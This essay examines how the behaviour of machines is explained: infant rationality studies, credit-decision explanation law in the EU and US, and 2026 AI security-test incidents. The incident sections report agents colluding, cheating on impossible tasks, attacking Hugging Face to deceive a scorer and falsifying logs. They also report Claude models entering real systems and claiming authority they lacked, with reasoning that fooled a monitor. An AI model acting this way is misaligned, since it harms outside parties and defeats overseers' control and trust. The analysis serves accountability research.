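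Infants look longer at what surprises them. The first group looked longer at the familiar curved path than at the new straight one, which suggests they had learned more than how the ball moved. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route to its target, and to have been surprised when it took a detour for no reason. The group that had watched pointless detours showed no sign of this expectation.

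Datteri and the original researchers take this to show that infants attribute both a goal and rationality. Two of those researchers, Csibra and Gergely (1998), soon offered a more cautious reading in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. They argued that an infant need only connect an action, an outcome and the physical obstacles, and judge whether the action is a sensible way to reach that outcome. All three are in the outside world, so the infant doesn't have to suppose that the ball believes or wants anything. They compared two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing only by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" attributes a desire for that result to the chicken.

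They admitted that their evidence couldn't rule out that infants do attribute desires. The two readings differ when an agent is mistaken. If somebody secretly removes a barrier, a person who still walks around it is acting senselessly given the facts, but sensibly given what she believes. Only an observer who attributes beliefs can still treat her as rational. The infant experiment is therefore quite a good test of whether infants attribute rationality, but testing whether they also attribute mental states would require a case of false belief.

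### A detour for a decision system

The same idea could work for a system that makes decisions, with an unnecessary request in place of the ball's detour. Suppose a loan program's task is to decide on applications as quickly as it can without guessing. One group of participants watches it ask several applicants for a payslip, each time because the file contains no income figure. A second group watches it ask for payslips even when the figure is there. Everyone then predicts what the program will do in three new cases:

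- **Complete file:** the income figure is in the file.
- **Old copy:** the figure is in the file, but the program is working from an earlier copy that lacks it.
- **New register:** the figure is missing, but the program has just gained access to a tax register and knows that it can look the figure up there.

| What a participant assumes about the program | Complete file | Old copy | New register |
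|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats what it did before | Asks for a payslip | Asks for a payslip | Asks for a payslip |
| It asks whenever it believes the figure is missing | Decides | Asks for a payslip | Asks for a payslip |
| It does what is quickest given the facts | Decides | Decides | Looks the figure up |
| It does what is sensible given its beliefs | Decides | Asks for a payslip | Looks the figure up |

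Each assumption leads to different predictions. The second is Datteri's "mentalistic design stance", since it connects beliefs to behaviour by a fixed rule. The third is infants' reasoning as Csibra and Gergely describe it, and the fourth is the full intentional stance. Comparing the two groups would also show whether people stop expecting sensible behaviour after watching the program waste an applicant's time. Paying participants for correct predictions would give them less reason to choose answers that merely sound good.

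A parole classifier can't make a detour because it takes no steps towards its score, so researchers could instead ask participants whether changing an irrelevant entry, such as the file number, would change a prisoner's score. People who expect the tool to weigh evidence sensibly should say no, and comparing their answers with what the tool does would show whether that expectation was correct.

Games can measure how much reasoning people expect from an opponent. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* used artificial opponents, each fixed at one level of strategic sophistication, to see how quickly people adapt to them. Suppose you have just played rock several times in rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who expects another rock will play paper, so you should play scissors. But if you think the opponent has foreseen your scissors and will play rock, you should play paper. Your choice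 shows how far ahead you think the opponent is looking. The researchers designed these opponents to imitate people, but researchers could also tell some participants that an opponent is a person and others that the same opponent is a program, then compare how much foresight each group attributes to it.

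## How the decisions of deployed systems are explained in law and in incident reports

A lender that refuses someone credit usually has a legal duty to say why in the European Union and the United States. Zerilli and his critics asked what kind of reasons people ought to accept from a machine, while judges and legislators have had to decide what a firm must disclose. In 2026 the makers of AI agents also had to explain their agents' behavior, after the agents broke into other companies' systems during tests.

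### A €10 phone contract

The main European ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. The firm told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the firm also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not explain the refusal.

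An expert appointed in Vienna thought CK should get her own data, the formula, and the value she received for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list other scores that the same rule produced over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because a customer could not easily understand either. Telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The firm cannot refuse to explain a decision because the system is complex. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

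A belief-desire explanation could meet this standard. "The system took your recent change of address as a sign that you might not pay" is short and clear. But it is acceptable only if the system did use the change of address. The firm also had to explain why its real assessment differed from the result it had sent CK, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a useful explanation of an automated decision names the factors without which the decision would have been different. This is close to the Court's suggestion about changing the data. But Taylor doubts that people can extract everything they need from opaque systems, and recommends judging such systems more by their outcomes. If she is right about a particular credit model, its owner will have difficulty complying with the ruling, which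 still requires an explanation of each decision.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, even when a person makes the final choice. Anyone whom such a decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide this explanation, not the company that built it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, so it mainly adds to the GDPR when an official weighed a score along with other evidence.

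It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the 2026 amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules for classifying them, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services. The amended article *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems. A lender could argue that no credit system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

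Article 86 does not mention the procedure "actually applied". An explanation such as "the score suggested that you might not repay, and the bank wanted to avoid bad loans" describes the role of the system and one element of the decision. It is open to argument whether this is clear and meaningful enough without the facts behind the score, but the Court's reading of similar words in the GDPR suggests that it isn't.

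### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without elaborating.

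The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 explaining that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty to give reasons. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents on many subjects in May 2025, but the duty is still law because Congress put it in the Act.

This standard is stricter than the European one about naming the right factors but requires less explanation of them. A lender can meet it without mentioning anything like a belief or a goal.

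### One refusal under three laws

Suppose a lender awards points for three facts and approves anyone who scores at least 60. Lena, who has just moved house and missed one payment last year, scores 45.

| Fact | Lena's points | Average for people who only just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 8 | 19 | 15 |
| Payment record | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Income | 25 | 24 | 23 |
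| Total | 45 | 61 | 63 |

The American commentary allows a lender to choose the main reasons by comparing an applicant either with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Compared with people who only just passed, Lena lost 11 points on her address and 6 on her payments, so her address comes first. Compared with all applicants, she lost 7 points on her address and 13 on her payments, so her payments come first. A notice listing both reasons would be accurate under either comparison.

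A European lender might instead tell Lena what would have changed the result. If a clean payment record is worth 30 points, she would have scored 63 without the missed payment and been approved. If a long stay at one address earns at most 22, even the full 22 would have left her with 59, too few for approval. She could not have learned from the American notice that a clean payment record would have changed the result but a longer stay at her address would not.

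Now suppose a loan officer saw Lena's score of 45, noticed that she had a temporary job, and refused her the loan after considering both. Under Article 86, the bank would have to tell her what part the score played and mention the job.

"The tool believed that you were a bad risk" would fail under all three laws, because it only restates the score. "The tool took your recent move and your missed payment as signs that you might not repay" would probably pass, but the lender could cite the move and the missed payment without mentioning the tool and still give everything the law requires.

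Suppose the tool scored Lena's postcode instead of her time at one address, and that new arrivals in her town all live in the same few postcodes. An explanation that cited her recent move might predict the tool's decisions very well, but it would still break the American rule, because the lender never scored that fact.

### Agents with a false belief about their test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

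They explain the attack largely by what the agents believed and wanted. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, the scorer did not make this check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

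This is a good belief-desire explanation. Without the false belief, it is hard to understand why agents that already had the answers would go on for days. Dennett thought that a false belief needs a special explanation, and here it is that the agents had read a public paper that described the check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also mentions the false belief, but it gives more weight to the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. The two explanations lead to different predictions about agents that already have the correct answer. Agents that mainly want to satisfy the scorer should stop if they are convincingly told that it checks only the answer, while agents that are still looking for a proper solution may carry on.

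### Testing what the models believed

Anthropic found that its Claude models had also entered outside systems during security tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. The company described the first three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to the report, Claude seemed to have attacked real targets in these cases because it mistakenly believed they were part of a simulation.

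In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment that also covered a fourth case. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since returned to particular points in the records, changed the evidence in front of the model, and rerun it many times. If a model acts because it believes something, evidence against that belief should change what it does.

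| Model and what it had said | What the researchers added | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the internet it had reached was simulated | Signs that the system was real | It carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5: the same | A direct statement that the system was real | It never carried on by the original route |
| Opus 4.7: the target was real but part of the exercise | A record showing a long-established business | It acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
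| Opus 4.7: the same | A notice that access was not permitted | It did so in 23%, mostly just reading data |
| Opus 4.7: the same | An instruction prohibiting access | It never did so |

Opus 4.7 behaved much as a belief-desire explanation predicts. It already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, while evidence that it lacked permission made a large difference. But its belief in its own authority was shallow. It claimed to be authorised in 75% of answers, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had.

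Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. At one point, signs of a real system led it to say that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead just as often. Its decision therefore can't have depended on that belief, at least at that level of confidence.

The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, whereas the original model had clearly said so of only 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Part of the gap may be reasonable, since the original model had been told that it had no internet access and the copies had not. But a reasonable agent would have reconsidered as contrary evidence accumulated, and the original model mostly did the opposite.

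The model's explanation of its own conduct also misled a monitor, another AI system that reads records and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see only what the model did, but about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning. An overseer who accepted the model's stated belief would therefore have been less likely to spot the problem than one who ignored it.

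### What each kind of account predicts

The philosopher Raphaël Millière has defended describing AI agents in terms of beliefs and goals, arguing that these descriptions summarise a lot of behaviour and yield testable predictions. In the Opus 4.7 experiments, for example, the description "it thinks it has permission" summarises thousands of steps, and the researchers used it to work out which evidence would stop the model.

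In the Hugging Face attack, the agents divided up work, took risks for the group and argued with one another, and some refused to take part. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that we can explain all this at once if we regard agents as broadly human-like, but need a new theory for each piece of behaviour if we regard them as ordinary programs.

That gives too much credit to the human-like account. People both join groups and refuse to join them, so an observer who knew only that the agents were like people could not have predicted which agents would join and which would refuse. OpenAI also has a different explanation for the cooperation. It had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the habit spread to tasks they were meant to do alone.

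This is part of a different kind of account, in terms of training and configuration. It makes predictions too, mostly about which models and tests will cause trouble:

- **Impossible tasks:** before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.
- **Missing safeguards:** OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during this test. With the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold.
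- **Rewarded cheating:** Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face case. None of its released models attacked in it, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

An agent's apparent beliefs are usually more useful to someone watching it work, and the list above is more useful to someone deciding how to set up the next test. But the two accounts conflict in another of Anthropic's experiments. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Nothing in the model's evidence or instructions had changed in between, so a rational agent should have obeyed equally often. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues mainly because it has already been continuing. This explanation is closer to one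 of Datteri's law-like rules than to a reason for acting.

### Who is responsible?

In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to what he sees as the technology industry's habit of explaining its products only by their intentions. He argues that this moves accountability from the design of a machine to the machine itself, and so away from the company that controls it. He still uses the intentional stance, often asking what a model is trying to do, but he thinks people should then ask where the "trying" came from and what the designers wanted.

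Salvaggio calls this second question the design stance, though this is not quite what Dennett means by the term. Someone predicting the agents' behaviour from what OpenAI meant them to do would have expected them to stay isolated. Explaining the attack requires knowing how the training and the test went wrong. Salvaggio's practical point still holds, because people made the decisions that let the training and the test go wrong.

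The companies' reports don't fit his description neatly. OpenAI discusses its missing safeguards and slow response at length. Anthropic's July explanation cited a false belief, but it made the incidents look like operational failures rather than a fault in the model. In September the company instead described the model as reckless and biased, which led it to revisit one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one version's training included impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls leaving out that training a mistake.

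Salvaggio has a stronger case on who checked what. METR's investigators examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning over a few weeks at most. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' aims, but relies mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff did.

Explaining an incident by a model's aims does not settle who is to blame. Goedecke imagines that a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face. People could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the interns had goals. The philosopher Tom Cochrane reaches a compatible conclusion in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), though he denies that agents have goals of their own. He grants that they develop unexpected sub-goals, but argues that people set the goals that ultimately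 drive them.

Describing agents as having aims can strengthen the case against a company. If agents given impossible tasks predictably look for ways to cheat, the people who set those tasks had a reason to isolate the agents properly. OpenAI also had more direct evidence. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. What people could foresee and prevent matters more here than whether the agents really wanted anything. We also can't use an agent's beliefs to decide how to divide the blame between Anthropic and the outside partner that built its tests.

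### The limits of case reports

An incident report describes what happened once, which may not be what usually happens. In another of the Claude cases, an unreleased research model broke into a stranger's system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Readers might conclude that it did not want to harm real people. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. If each further stretch of ten steps brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 200 steps would be

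1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68

If instead the model's decisions were closely linked, so that a run that continued once would probably keep continuing, the chance could be far lower. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate, and can't tell from the original record because it contains only one ending.

The reruns have their own weaknesses, since another Claude model often had to invent the replies of the outside systems. Some reruns also began after the model had done something harmful, which may partly explain why it carried on. Tools for reading the models' internal activity gave hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers the hints inconclusive.

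The records in the Hugging Face case are not fully reliable. The agents looked for ways to falsify them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR's analysis was also limited to agents that had used the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. Many of these may have had impossible tasks and wanted to pass too. To find out why only some agents joined the attack, researchers would need to compare the 700 attackers with agents that had the same tasks and opportunity but did not join.
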